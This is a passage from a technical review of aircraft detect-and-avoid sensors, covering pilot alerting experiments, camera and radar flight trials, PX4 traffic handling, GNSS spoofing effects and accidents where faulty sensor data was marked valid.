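|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nautical miles | 72% | 3% |
| 2.0 nautical miles | 17% | 3% |
| 2.5 nautical miles | 3% | 0% |
| 3.0 nautical miles | 0% | 0% |

At the three shorter ranges, some or all encounters began with an urgent alert. Pilots took about 7 seconds to respond to it regardless of range, so they could not make up for a late alert. When the first alert came less than 25 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, 73% of encounters lost well clear, compared with 2% when it came at least 25 seconds before. NASA recommended a minimum range of 2.5 nautical miles. No encounters lost well clear at 3 miles, but there were so few that this result is consistent with a true loss rate of up to 8%.

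The size of the protected volume also affects the warning time. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, twelve pilots used a sensor range of 3.5 miles with that smaller volume, which had no time limit, and with an alternative that had one. They got an average of 53 seconds' warning with the smaller volume and 46 with the alternative. They rarely lost well clear with either.

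Monk lists sensor noise, delay and the time needed to declare a track as matters still to consider. These could use up much of the margin. If a tracker needs five seconds to confirm an aircraft closing at 270 knots, the fastest case in the experiment, the aircraft covers 0.37 nautical miles in that time. A sensor with a 2.5-mile range then performs more like one with a 2.1-mile range.

Pilots' own manoeuvres also took traffic out of the radar's view. With short-range sensors, pilots had to turn sharply, by an average of 99 degrees in fast encounters, and the radar covered only 110 degrees to either side. If another aircraft is 20 degrees to the left and the drone turns 99 degrees right, the aircraft ends up 119 degrees to the left and out of view. The pilot may then turn back towards it. The Daedalean detector covers the same 220 degrees, so its display should keep showing aircraft that leave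 its view and clearly mark their positions as extrapolated.

### Alarms that state a likelihood

An alarm could show the pilot how likely a conflict is, for example by using amber for a possible conflict and red for a probable one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared such an alarm with a simple on-off one. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half of the aircraft were on course to come too close. The on-off alarm was right about 75% of the time and made equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

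The graded alarm did not help overall. Tracking was about 7% worse with it, and pilots detected conflicts no more accurately. They responded faster when the joystick task was easy but slower when it was hard. In a second experiment, twelve other students used alarms that gave false alarms more often, and the graded version again did not help overall. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments, also found that graded alarms did not make up for the problems caused by frequent false alarms.

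The design may have given the graded alarm little chance to succeed. In the first experiment, the on-off alarm was right 78% of the time when it sounded. The graded alarm's top level was right 81% of the time, so a red alert gave pilots almost no extra information. The middle level was right 48% of the time, which gave them no clear reason to act or to ignore it. A graded alarm might do better if its top level were right 95% of the time and each level called for a different response. The results are still a warning for designers who want to display a neural network's confidence, because a pilot who sees 0.6 instead of 0.8 also needs to know what to do differently.

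Pilots mostly did better when the alarm gave more false alarms and fewer misses. With the on-off alarm, each 14-minute run of 80 aircraft in the second experiment had 16 false alarms and 4 misses, instead of 10 of each. Pilots sometimes responded about a second later, but they distinguished conflicts from safe passes much better. If both kinds of error are equally common, their scores correspond to about 95% correct answers, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Tracking error was also 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots spent less time checking the traffic display because the alarm rarely missed a conflict, but they can't fully explain the gain in accuracy. Colcombe's dissertation instead reports worse tracking when false alarms were more frequent.

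About 70% of the alarms in the second experiment were genuine. The hazard analysis gave an example with ten false failure warnings for every true one, a far higher proportion of false alarms than these students experienced. Wickens and Colcombe caution against applying their result to such cases.

Pilots also differ in how much they use an alarm. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System for the Cockpit Display* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005) compared pilots who had automated alerts with similar pilots who had none. About half of those with alerts relied on them and did better, but only on difficult problems. The team found no harm when the alerts were wrong, although the alerts led pilots to underestimate the time left before closest approach.

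In these alarm experiments, the other aircraft stayed visible on the display even when the system missed an alert, and a pilot who kept checking could find it. When a camera misses a glider, the display shows no symbol for it, so the results probably understate the danger of a silent failure.

### Lookout with a traffic aid

Pilots in experiments know that conflicts are coming. Monk's participants met four in each 45-minute session, whereas Mueller and colleagues cite an estimate of less than one encounter with a transponderless aircraft in every five flight hours. Conflicts were therefore more than 25 times as frequent in the simulator. A few hours of frequent conflicts can't show whether pilots would still watch for traffic after a hundred uneventful flights.

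Electronic conspicuity devices, which are common in British light aircraft and gliders, transmit an aircraft's position, receive the positions of others, or do both. Many of them use incompatible signals. Jarvis (2023) surveyed 2,084 pilots for *Investigation into the Human Factors Effects of Electronic Conspicuity Devices* and calculated that a device would detect another respondent's aircraft about half the time on average. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because pilots who own a device are more likely to answer a survey about such devices.

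Pilots overestimated this chance by about 10 to 20%, and their estimates were unrelated to the equipment they had. When they saw an aircraft that their device had missed, 43% felt anger or another negative emotion, which suggests that they had expected it to appear. Still, the devices seem useful, since three-fifths of the pilots who answered the question believed that theirs had prevented a collision or near miss at least once.

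Some pilots ignored their device, switched it off or left it at home because it gave too many alerts in busy areas, where collisions are most likely. This was a stronger reaction to false or unhelpful alarms than the one-second delay in the laboratory, perhaps because the students could not turn their alarm off.

Jarvis also recorded where pilots looked during four flights. In one of them, a helicopter crew saw a symbol for an aircraft 10 to 12 miles ahead and searched for it for two and a half minutes, although they could not have seen it for at least the first two. The pilot had earlier scanned the whole horizon, but now looked back and forth between the tablet and a small patch of sky. Meanwhile, a second aircraft was close by on the right, where the pilot never looked. It was making radio calls but did not appear on the display, and the crew assumed that the calls came from the aircraft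 they were searching for.

This flight casts doubt on the hazard analysis's assumption that crews watch for traffic as carefully with a detector as without one. Even an accurate symbol can draw attention away from an aircraft that the sensor has missed. A camera would avoid part of the problem, since it detects aircraft only within a few miles, where a pilot has some chance of seeing them too. But a camera track has no call sign, so a crew could just as easily match it with the wrong radio call.

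On another flight, an instructor without a useful traffic symbol scanned the sky thoroughly for three minutes in excellent visibility and still missed an aircraft that passed 400 to 500 metres away, so careful lookout is a weak backup for a failed sensor. On a different flight, six aircraft came within about a mile without appearing on the pilot's TCAS display. That pilot knew how much the display missed, treated it as a bonus and kept looking outside as usual. Jarvis suggests that this habit developed because the display so rarely showed light aircraft. If so, pilots could come to rely more on a better detector and be less prepared for its rare failures. Four flights with different pilots and aircraft can illustrate such effects but can't show how common they are.

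### Display proposals for camera tracks

Cima and colleagues propose three ways to help pilots judge camera tracks: separate symbols for camera and TCAS traffic, a small picture of each detected aircraft, and colours to distinguish measured points from extrapolated ones. Their report excludes human factors, so it presents no tests of these ideas with pilots. Other work has tested some related designs.

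In the closest test of separate symbols for each sensor, Kramer and Norman (2000) had ten pilots fly simulated approaches and departures for NASA. The display used either a different symbol shape for each sensor or the same shapes for all. The simulated aircraft was a proposed supersonic airliner, so the task differed from that of a light-aircraft pilot weighing a transmitted altitude against one estimated by a camera. Separate symbols would help that pilot only if training made clear that camera estimates are less certain.

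The picture is the most intuitive of the three proposals, but it works best for aircraft that are already easy to see. If three of the 12-megapixel cameras share the 220-degree view, the glider's wings would span about 25 pixels at 2,000 metres and its fuselage would be one or two pixels high. Enlarging that image might not convince a pilot that it shows an aircraft. While a track is extrapolated, the detector has no current picture of the glider, so the display would have to show an old one and should give its age.

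Cima and colleagues rate a misleading picture as a minor failure because they assume it does not affect the crew's decision to avoid traffic. But they also describe a zoomed-in picture as clear proof of a correct detection. If pilots treat it as proof, they may dismiss a real track when the system sends a picture of the wrong part of the sky. Testing the minor rating requires an experiment in which some of the pictures pilots see are wrong.

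*Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information and Pilot Bias in Time-to-Contact Judgments* reports an experiment in which 14 general aviation pilots judged which aircraft would arrive first. Pilots tend to choose the nearest aircraft even when a faster one will get there sooner. Added cues, including a change of colour, reduced this bias. A data tag beside the symbol cut response times from 4.50 to 4.13 seconds and raised pilots' confidence from 72 to 79 out of 100. Greater confidence is welcome when the data are good, but the display should usually lower pilots' confidence in an extrapolated track.

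Using colour for extrapolated points could also confuse pilots, because traffic displays already use yellow and red for urgency. If an extrapolated glider were on a collision course, its colour would have to show both urgency and extrapolation. A dashed or faded outline could mark extrapolation instead, leaving colour to show urgency. Another option is the symbol's fill, which TCAS uses to mark nearby aircraft. Chandra (2011) showed traffic videos to 101 corporate and airline pilots to find out whether that use of fill is worth keeping, and argues that symbols should show only information that pilots can use effectively. The distinction between measured and extrapolated points meets that standard if it prompts a pilot to search a wider area or allow more room.

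Uncertainty could also appear directly on the map. The patent *Graphical symbology for depicting traffic position, navigation uncertainty, and data quality* describes a semi-transparent ellipse around each aircraft, and Kar, Agarwal and colleagues (2013) patented a display for traffic data of reduced quality in *System and method for displaying degraded traffic data*. A design can be patented without evidence that pilots interpret it correctly. On a map 15 centimetres wide that covers 6 nautical miles, the glider's 95% limits would make an ellipse about 8 millimetres long and 1 millimetre wide. A pilot could see that the distance is doubtful, but would still have to work out which way to turn.

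The NASA results favour bands for that decision. The avoidance software can include the uncertainty when it calculates the bands, as the second version of DAIDALUS does, and the pilot only has to choose a heading outside them. An ellipse or a dashed symbol would be more useful for searching the sky and for deciding how far to trust a single track. Mueller and colleagues did not test bands combined with such symbols, and an experiment that does should include large, steady errors and tracks that disappear without warning.

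## Flight trials and systems in service

Loose cables, mistyped settings and radar echoes from the ground all caused trouble in the flight trials that Canada's National Research Council ran with the regulator, Transport Canada, in 2022 and 2023. Laboratory tests and simulations tend to leave out such problems.

### Three sensors on one helicopter

*Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (Ellis and Jennings, 2024) describes trials of three commercial sensors on a Bell 205 helicopter, which stood in for a drone. The sensors were Iris Automation's Casia X camera system and two radars, Echodyne's EchoFlight and Fortem's R20i. A smaller helicopter and a Harvard, a single-engine training aeroplane, made 80 approaches to the Bell 205. On most approaches, a phone app gave the approaching pilot the track and speed to reach a chosen point at the same moment as the Bell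 205, with a height difference to keep them apart. Precise navigation equipment on both aircraft recorded their true positions.

| | Casia X camera | EchoFlight radar |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches analysed | 77 | 49 |
| Aircraft missed | 22 (29%) | 10 (20%) |
| False tracks | 0 | 2,812 |
| Average distance at first detection | 1,103 m | 1,990 m |
| Average warning before closest approach | 22 s | 43 s |
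| Standard deviation of distance error | 225 m | 12 m |
| Standard deviation of direction error | 0.6° | 8.9° |

The camera missed all 18 aircraft below the horizon, where the ground was behind them, but only 2 of the 59 above it, and Ellis and Jennings do not explain those 2. The team flew only when visibility was at least 10 nautical miles and never placed the other aircraft in front of a low sun, so the weather does not account for the difference. Iris Automation responded that the trials used software from May 2022 and that later versions detect aircraft against the ground much better, but it gave no figures.

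The reported figures overstate the radar's accuracy. Most of its false tracks came from ground echoes, and the team removed them by comparing each track with the other aircraft's true position, which no operator could do in service. This also removed tracks with large errors. Echodyne pointed out that the radar was reporting any track with a confidence above 20%, when 70% or more is typical for detect and avoid. The team had chosen to accept false tracks to avoid missing real ones.

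The radar measures distance better, and the camera measures direction better. At 1,000 metres, the radar's direction error amounts to about 157 metres sideways, compared with about 10 metres for the camera. Combining the radar's distance with the camera's direction would give a much better position than either sensor alone. But the Casia X sent each position as a latitude and longitude, which mixes its good direction with its poor distance. The message included no covariance, so a receiver could not separate them again. Iris Automation says the device has other outputs that keep the more accurate angles.

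Classification errors may also have affected the distance estimates. The camera overestimated the distance to the helicopter by an average of 180 metres, but to the aeroplane by only 35 metres. Ellis and Jennings found several occasions when the software had classified the helicopter as a small aeroplane, which could have led it to assume the wrong size, though they did not confirm this explanation.

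The radar's distance error was usually small but sometimes drifted beyond 100 metres. Ellis and Jennings suspect that the radar had lost the aircraft and was extrapolating, or had split one track into two. A "measured or extrapolated" label in the recorded data would have helped settle the question.

Neither sensor gave a remote pilot much time to respond. At the glider's closing speed of 65 metres a second, the camera's average detection distance leaves 17 seconds, less than the 19 seconds Chen and colleagues allow.

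### Faults between the sensor and the receiver

The R20i produced the clearest case of a silent failure. Its network connection to the recording computer sometimes dropped, probably because of a loose cable and the helicopter's vibration, and the receiving program did not try to reconnect. The radar's web page continued to show tracks and a valid status while the program received no data. The team collected data from this radar on only 45 of 79 test points. A health message from the radar could not have exposed this fault, because the radar was working. The receiving program needed its own timer, like the one ARINC 429 receivers use to detect missing words.

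The Casia X could also appear ready when its installation was incomplete. It did not send its regular "heartbeat" message, but it still sent a text message reporting that its software was operational, which could mislead an installer who read only the text. Ellis and Jennings recommend a display that shows which input is missing, such as the aircraft's attitude.

A typing error in a settings file stopped the EchoFlight radar from acquiring tracks below an elevation of 5 degrees, and the team had to leave three flights out of its analysis. The radar had no fault to report because it was working as configured. It could have reported the limits of its search area with its tracks, and a receiver could have compared those limits with the intended ones.

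Small alignment errors also matter. If the sensor and the aircraft's attitude instruments disagree by 2 degrees, an aircraft 2 kilometres away appears about 70 metres from its true position. Ellis and Jennings warn that the cheap gyroscopes on small drones could cause such errors. The sensor can include these errors in its stated uncertainty only if someone has measured the alignment.

Ellis and Jennings conclude that a sensor's performance depends heavily on how well it is integrated, and that nobody can assess a sensor apart from the aircraft and airspace in which it will operate. The evidence is convincing for the radars, whose results changed with their settings and connections, but weaker for the camera, which had no adjustable detection settings and missed every aircraft below the horizon. A better installation would probably not have prevented those misses. The detailed R20i results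 are not public because Fortem asked the council to withhold them after the connection and configuration problems.

### Radar tracks in ACAS Xr

The EchoFlight radar flew again in 2025, in a Sagetech Avionics project for the FAA. The company's *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* describes 270 encounters in North Dakota that used a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for rotorcraft. The prototype received tracks from the airborne EchoFlight and from two ground radar systems, DeTect and Vantis.

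One objective was "continuous validation and health monitoring" of radar tracks by checking them against other sensors. In flight, the tracking software compared the positions reported by each source. If two tracks were close enough, it treated them as one aircraft and used the better source; otherwise, it kept them as separate aircraft. After each flight, engineers compared the radar tracks with the other aircraft's ADS-B reports and measured the delay from time stamps.

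This is track matching more than health monitoring, because Sagetech describes no function that would declare a radar unhealthy after repeated disagreements. When sources disagreed, an extra aircraft usually appeared in the traffic picture. In one encounter, the software tracked the real aircraft by ADS-B and also created five radar tracks for it at wrong distances and altitudes. A pilot would see the extra aircraft but no indication that the radar was at fault.

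Neither ground radar met the standard's requirement to maintain a track for 95% of the time:

| | DeTect | Vantis, using radar alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with a track | 29–100%, average about 75% | 34–100%; 6 of 34 runs reached 95% |
| Interval between reports | About 3 s | 1 s or less |
| Typical delay in reaching ACAS Xr | More than 3 s | About 0.5–0.7 s |
| Altitude measured by the radar | None | None |

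The team had to modify the DeTect radar data before ACAS Xr could use them. It repeated each report so that ACAS Xr received one every second, which could make old data look new. The reports also lacked usable accuracy data, so the team created the covariances that ACAS Xr requires. ACAS Xr's decisions therefore depended partly on the team's estimate of the radar's errors.

The missing altitude came from the other aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts. In the DeTect tests, the team simulated an aircraft without a transponder by blocking its signals at the input to ACAS Xr. The aircraft was still transmitting, so even these encounters seem to have used its broadcast altitude. The glider in the running example would not broadcast its altitude.

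Vantis often did not provide an independent comparison between sensors. The network sends an aircraft's ADS-B position whenever it has one, so good agreement with ADS-B may only mean that both tracks came from the same broadcast. To get radar tracks, the team had to switch off the other aircraft's transponder, which also removed the ADS-B positions needed to check them. A health monitor that relied on this comparison would have the same weakness.

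Sagetech found the EchoFlight's tracks "typically not useful" for surveillance or for choosing a manoeuvre. One aircraft often appeared as several tracks, and the reported altitudes ranged over about 2,000 feet while the other aircraft flew level. The results improved over three days as the team adjusted the settings, the flights moved higher and wildfire smoke thinned. Because all three changed together, it is unclear which helped most. The ACAS Xr tracker sometimes added to the errors by starting several tracks from the scattered data and extrapolating them in the wrong direction.

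Sagetech concludes that ACAS Xr usually gave meaningful traffic information and advice from radar alone, but some of the advice was confusing. Guidance disappeared for several seconds, and advice to turn left often changed to turn right as the aircraft reached their closest point. The conclusion rests on the altered DeTect data, so it provides little evidence of how ACAS Xr would perform with that radar's unmodified output.

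### A drone that avoids traffic by camera

A group at Carnegie Mellon University tested automatic avoidance, which the Canadian team did not. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's six-rotor drone, which carried a 1.6-kilogram package of cameras and a computer. The package used an extended version of the AirTrack detector, processed images eight times a second and steered the drone without a pilot's help.

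The detector passed the avoidance logic the other aircraft's distance, direction, speed and heading, but no uncertainty, confidence, health status or label distinguishing measured from extrapolated values. Internally, the tracker treated distance as less certain than direction and used separate Kalman filters so that poor distance estimates would not degrade its direction estimates. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for uncertainty mainly in advance, by calculating how far away detections should be reliable. These distances were 287 metres for a small drone and 525 metres for a larger, faster one, leaving about 14 and 13 seconds respectively in a head-on encounter.

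The avoidance logic used a *control barrier function*, a formula that gives a negative value when the aircraft are safely apart:

$$h = c + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\dot d$$

Here *d* is the distance between the aircraft, *ḋ* its rate of change (negative while they converge) and *d*<sub>min</sub> the minimum distance to maintain. The tuned constants *c*, *n* and *k* were 0.01, 0.3 and 0.2. The controller searched fifty times a second for the smallest change to the planned flight that would stop *h* from rising too fast.

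The formula treats the reported distance as exact. If the other aircraft is 100 metres away and the detector reports 150, *h* falls by about 0.5, as if the aircraft were closing 2.6 metres a second more slowly than they are. If the detector misses the other aircraft, the avoidance logic does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the formal safety guarantee requires accurate detections at all times.

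The team simulated 12,000 encounters and flew 17. Every encounter would have brought the aircraft too close if the drone had kept to its plan. The table shows how often they still came too close with ViSafe running, for the three types of encounter that the team both simulated and flew above and below the horizon:

| Position of the other aircraft | Simulation | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
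| Below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |

None of the other five flights came too close. They included two head-on encounters with a closing speed of 144 kilometres an hour, which the team says is a record for avoidance by camera alone. The flights show that a small computer can complete the whole process in time, but they are too few to establish a failure rate. Six flights without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 39%.

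ViSafe also defined "too close" differently from the usual definition of a near mid-air collision, which has a horizontal limit of 500 feet (152 metres). In the fastest encounters, ViSafe increased the average minimum distance from 31 metres to 46, both well inside that limit. Such distances may be acceptable between two small drones on a test range, but not between a drone and a glider with a person on board.

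ViSafe and the Casia X both did badly when the ground was behind the other aircraft. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the fast-changing background and to biases the network learned from its training images. A sensor that reports its detection range for each part of its view could report a shorter range below the horizon.

### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista in late 2026

Daedalean's detector has two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Neither appears to have been certified by early December 2026. The US avionics company Avidyne applied for approval of PilotEye in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected to finish the process by early 2025. AIN's *Situational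 Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* later gave the end of 2025 as the expected date. AOPA reported that the third of four audits was due to begin in summer 2025.

AIN adds that Daedalean is seeking approval for both versions at development assurance level C. In the heaviest class of small aeroplane, that level is normally for systems whose failure would have a major effect, but Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced loss as hazardous, which is more severe, when traffic is approaching. Daedalean may have chosen level C because PilotEye is meant for lighter aircraft. The level is also more suitable for a product that informs a pilot than for one that steers an aircraft.

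PilotEye shows traffic to the pilot on a cockpit display. Avidyne has been connecting PilotEye to its own displays, and Aerospace Testing International reports that it will work with any standards-based traffic display. This makes the detector easier to install in existing aircraft, but a display built for transponder traffic may be unable to show that a distance is uncertain by 300 metres or that a position is extrapolated, even if the detector's message includes this information.

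Public performance figures are limited. Warwick reported in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System* that the system detected traffic at up to 2.5 nautical miles in tests with the helicopter maker Leonardo. That is slightly more than the 2.4 miles that the camera standard requires for small aircraft straight ahead, but a maximum does not show how often the system detects aircraft at that distance. Because the Casia X's figure of 1,103 metres is an average, the two figures cannot be used to rank the systems.

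Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that the network does not learn in flight and always gives the same output for the same input. Its tests are therefore repeatable, but it will also repeat any mistake when given the same input.

### How PX4 handles a traffic report

Many drones run PX4, an open-source autopilot. *Detect and Avoid*, part of its public documentation, explains how the autopilot processes reports from aircraft that broadcast their positions. PX4 discards reports that are invalid, too old or about the drone itself, then checks whether the other aircraft are too close or soon will be. Depending on its settings, it can warn the operator or make the drone hold position, return, land or shut down, but it does not calculate a route around the traffic.

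PX4 can also block *arming*, the step that enables the motors, if nearby traffic would already require an automatic response. With the default settings, PX4 only warns about traffic, so traffic does not block arming. A separate optional check for a working traffic receiver is closer to a health check.

If a report lacks the other aircraft's velocity, one of PX4's two operating modes rejects it. The other, based on ASTM F3442, accepts it and normally treats the aircraft as stationary. Suppose a drone flying at 40 metres a second and a glider flying at 25 approach head-on, and the operator has set the early alert to look 20 seconds ahead. PX4 should alert at 610 + 65 × 20 = 1,910 metres. Without the glider's velocity, it alerts at 610 + 40 × 20 = 1,410 metres, almost 8 seconds later.

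PX4 also ignores the kind of altitude in a report. Some aircraft send altitude based on air pressure, and others send height from satellite navigation. When the pressure is 20 hectopascals from standard, the two can differ by about 165 metres. PX4 compares the numbers directly, although its default vertical limit for well clear is only 76 metres, so it could miss a conflict or report a false one.

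PX4's calculation also does not use position uncertainty. PX4 receives many reports in a standard message whose fields Ellis and Jennings list. The message includes validity flags and the time since the last communication, but it has no field for position accuracy or integrity, so a broadcast accurate to 10 metres cannot be distinguished from one accurate to 1,000 metres.

The Casia X used this same message for its camera tracks in the Canadian trials, though not with PX4. PX4 would treat a camera track sent this way as a broadcast from the other aircraft, and would ignore it if it had no identifier. A glider without a transponder does not transmit an identifier, so the camera's manufacturer would have to invent one.

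PX4's handling of lost data is more troubling. In documented tests, an aircraft that stops reporting stays on the conflict list for about 20 seconds. PX4 then sends a short coded message that the entry is out of date. If no other conflicts remain, it also reports that "all conflicts" are "solved". "Traffic data lost" would be more accurate, because the other aircraft may have left, or its transmitter or the drone's receiver may have failed.

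### Jamming and spoofing

Interference with satellite navigation is a natural test of the ADS-B quality fields. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with noise. As an aircraft's receiver loses satellites, its position estimate becomes less certain, and the aircraft normally broadcasts a larger containment radius or stops sending a position. Once this change reaches an avoidance system, the system can reject the report, so the fields work as intended.

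*Spoofing* replaces the satellite signals with false ones. If the false signals agree with one another, the receiver can calculate a wrong position and still pass its own consistency checks. The aircraft may then broadcast that position with values that indicate high accuracy and integrity. These quality fields describe the errors expected from genuine signals, and none has a code to indicate spoofing.

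If one transmitter deceives two aircraft, both may calculate nearly the same false position, so their broadcasts could place them almost at the same point when they are 20 kilometres apart. If it deceives only one, a real threat could appear far away.

ACAS Xa is better protected than a receiver that relies on broadcasts alone, because the distance it gets from transponder replies would reveal position errors caused by spoofing or jamming. PX4 would probably accept a spoofed report, and it might also accept one degraded by jamming if the position was still marked valid.

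Cameras and radars measure relative position directly, but spoofing can still affect the positions they report. The Casia X uses the host aircraft's position to convert a sighting to latitude and longitude. If the host's position is wrong by 5 kilometres, the traffic's reported position is wrong by the same amount. The error cancels if the receiver subtracts the same false position, but not if it compares the track with another aircraft's genuine broadcast. Sending distance and direction instead avoids this problem.

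An aircraft could also check its own position by camera. Daedalean's navigation system compares the ground below with a stored map and, according to Future Transport News, reports the uncertainty of its result. The company's chief executive told Vertical that a helicopter had used the system to fly a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite signals. Such a system could show that the aircraft's own satellite position was false. The aircraft would still need a transponder reply, a radar echo or a sighting of another aircraft to check that aircraft's broadcast.

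## Accidents in which a sensor's status misled its users

Without any jamming or spoofing, sensors have also sent wrong values marked as valid, and people have died as a result. These accidents show how automatic systems and crews respond to a misleading status, but they can't show how often a camera would fail in the same way, because most of the sensors involved measured height, airspeed or acceleration, not traffic. Every accident also had other causes, such as training, maintenance or crew decisions. Investigators rarely study a flight on which a failure flag worked and the crew changed to another instrument, so accident reports contain few examples of status reporting succeeding.

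### Wrong values marked as valid

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at almost 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter showed −8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had reported a fault, which it did not. The autothrottle therefore reduced thrust to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The aircraft slowed, stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

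The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working. It kept raising the nose to hold the approach path, while the autothrottle did not supply the thrust this required. The two systems were using heights almost 2,000 feet apart, and neither compared its height with the other's.

The crew received no message that an altimeter had failed. They could see a reading of −8 feet on the captain's display and a label showing that the autothrottle had entered its landing mode. This mode normally engages below 27 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*. The crew had joined the approach late and had to descend to reach the correct path, so low thrust seemed normal and they missed the change. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Dutch board, treats the crash as an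 "automation surprise".

Radio altimeter faults were already the most common maintenance complaint on Turkish Airlines' 737s. Albright writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* (2016) that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could reduce thrust in flight, but expected the cockpit's other warnings to alert the crew. Cima and colleagues make a similar assumption when they rate an announced failure as minor because the crew will respond.

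People still disagree about how much blame the design deserves, though the disagreement doesn't change the technical finding. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a combination of causes, including the controllers' handling of the approach and the crew's failure to abandon it. Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 *New York Times* investigation which claimed that the Dutch inquiry had left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials.

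After the crash, 737 crews were advised not to use the autopilot or autothrottle for landing when the radio altimeters disagree. This helps only if the crew notice the disagreement. The Dutch board also asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable, and asked regulators to ensure that the autothrottle responds better to wrong heights. The second request matters more for receivers of traffic data, because no sensor is perfectly reliable. A receiver should compare independent sources even when all of them report that they are working.

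Systems that compare sensors must also handle brief errors. On 7 October 2008, one of three air data inertial reference units on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending spikes, short bursts of wrong values among correct ones. These units measure airspeed, altitude, motion and *angle of attack*, the angle at which air meets the wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) that the unit had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The unit marked the resulting air data as valid because its self-test, which covered almost every expected fault, did not cover this one.

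The flight control computers normally averaged the angle of attack from the first two units. If either value differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not for a second one 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers then pitched the aircraft down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

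Stall and overspeed alarms sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was not close to a stall or an overspeed. A message reported a fault in the inertial half of the unit, but no message identified the air data as faulty. New messages kept pushing the old ones down the screen, so the crew could not work through the list. The captain compared his display with the first officer's and the standby instruments, then flew by the standby instruments for the rest of the flight.

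The spikes began two minutes before the first pitch-down. A receiver that counted disagreements could have stopped using the unit in that time, especially since half of the unit had already reported a fault. A traffic system's tracker needs a similar count. If it rejects repeated wrong distances but keeps treating the sensor as equally reliable, it will eventually accept a bad measurement that happens to pass the test.

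The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous. It was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, within the permitted rate. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that Airbus nevertheless redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it. The manufacturer also improved the unit's self-test. Investigators never established what had triggered the fault, so better detection was the more realistic remedy.

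British investigators are examining a more recent air-data failure. *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026, a fault in one air-data system set off two stall warnings on a British Airways A320neo approaching London Heathrow. The crew declared an emergency.

### A warning that stopped during the stall

Air France flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed probes, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilot flying had raised the nose until the wings stalled.

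The stall warning used the angle of attack, which the aircraft measured with small vanes. The computers treated the vane readings as invalid below a measured airspeed of 60 knots, because a vane needs airflow to point in the right direction. When the pilot wrongly kept the nose high as the aircraft fell, the measured speed dropped below that limit and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

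Air France 447's stall warning sounded more than 70 times while the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet a minute, according to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew either thought the warnings were false alarms or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. A continuous warning might not have saved them, since they had failed to respond to almost a minute of the stall warning before its first long silence.

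There was a reason for the computers to reject the readings, but not for them to treat the missing readings as the end of the stall. A silent stall warning could mean either that the aircraft was flying normally or that the system could not tell. Similarly, an empty traffic list could mean either that there is no traffic nearby or that the system cannot detect it.

The French investigation agency, BEA, asked EASA to review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. In a pilots' forum exchange between Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), one of them pointed out that EASA had already changed its rule for large aeroplanes since the crash. Once a stall warning starts, it must now continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about the value at which the warning began.

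Traffic alerts could follow a similar rule. Suppose the glider disappears into the glare of a low sun ten seconds before closest approach. When the tracker deletes the track, the alert should change to "traffic data lost" and remain until a new measurement shows that the glider has passed, or until enough time has gone by for it to be well away. PX4 instead announces that all conflicts are "solved" after an aircraft stops reporting. Persistent alerts would also prolong false alarms from false tracks, so the designer still needs a time limit.

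### A failed sensor that came back into use

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 (9M-MRG) was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its display showed that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

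The ATSB traced the event to a sensor that had failed four years earlier. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives the history of the aircraft's air data inertial reference unit, which contained six accelerometers and several other spare parts:

| Date | What failed inside the unit | New message |
|---|---|---|
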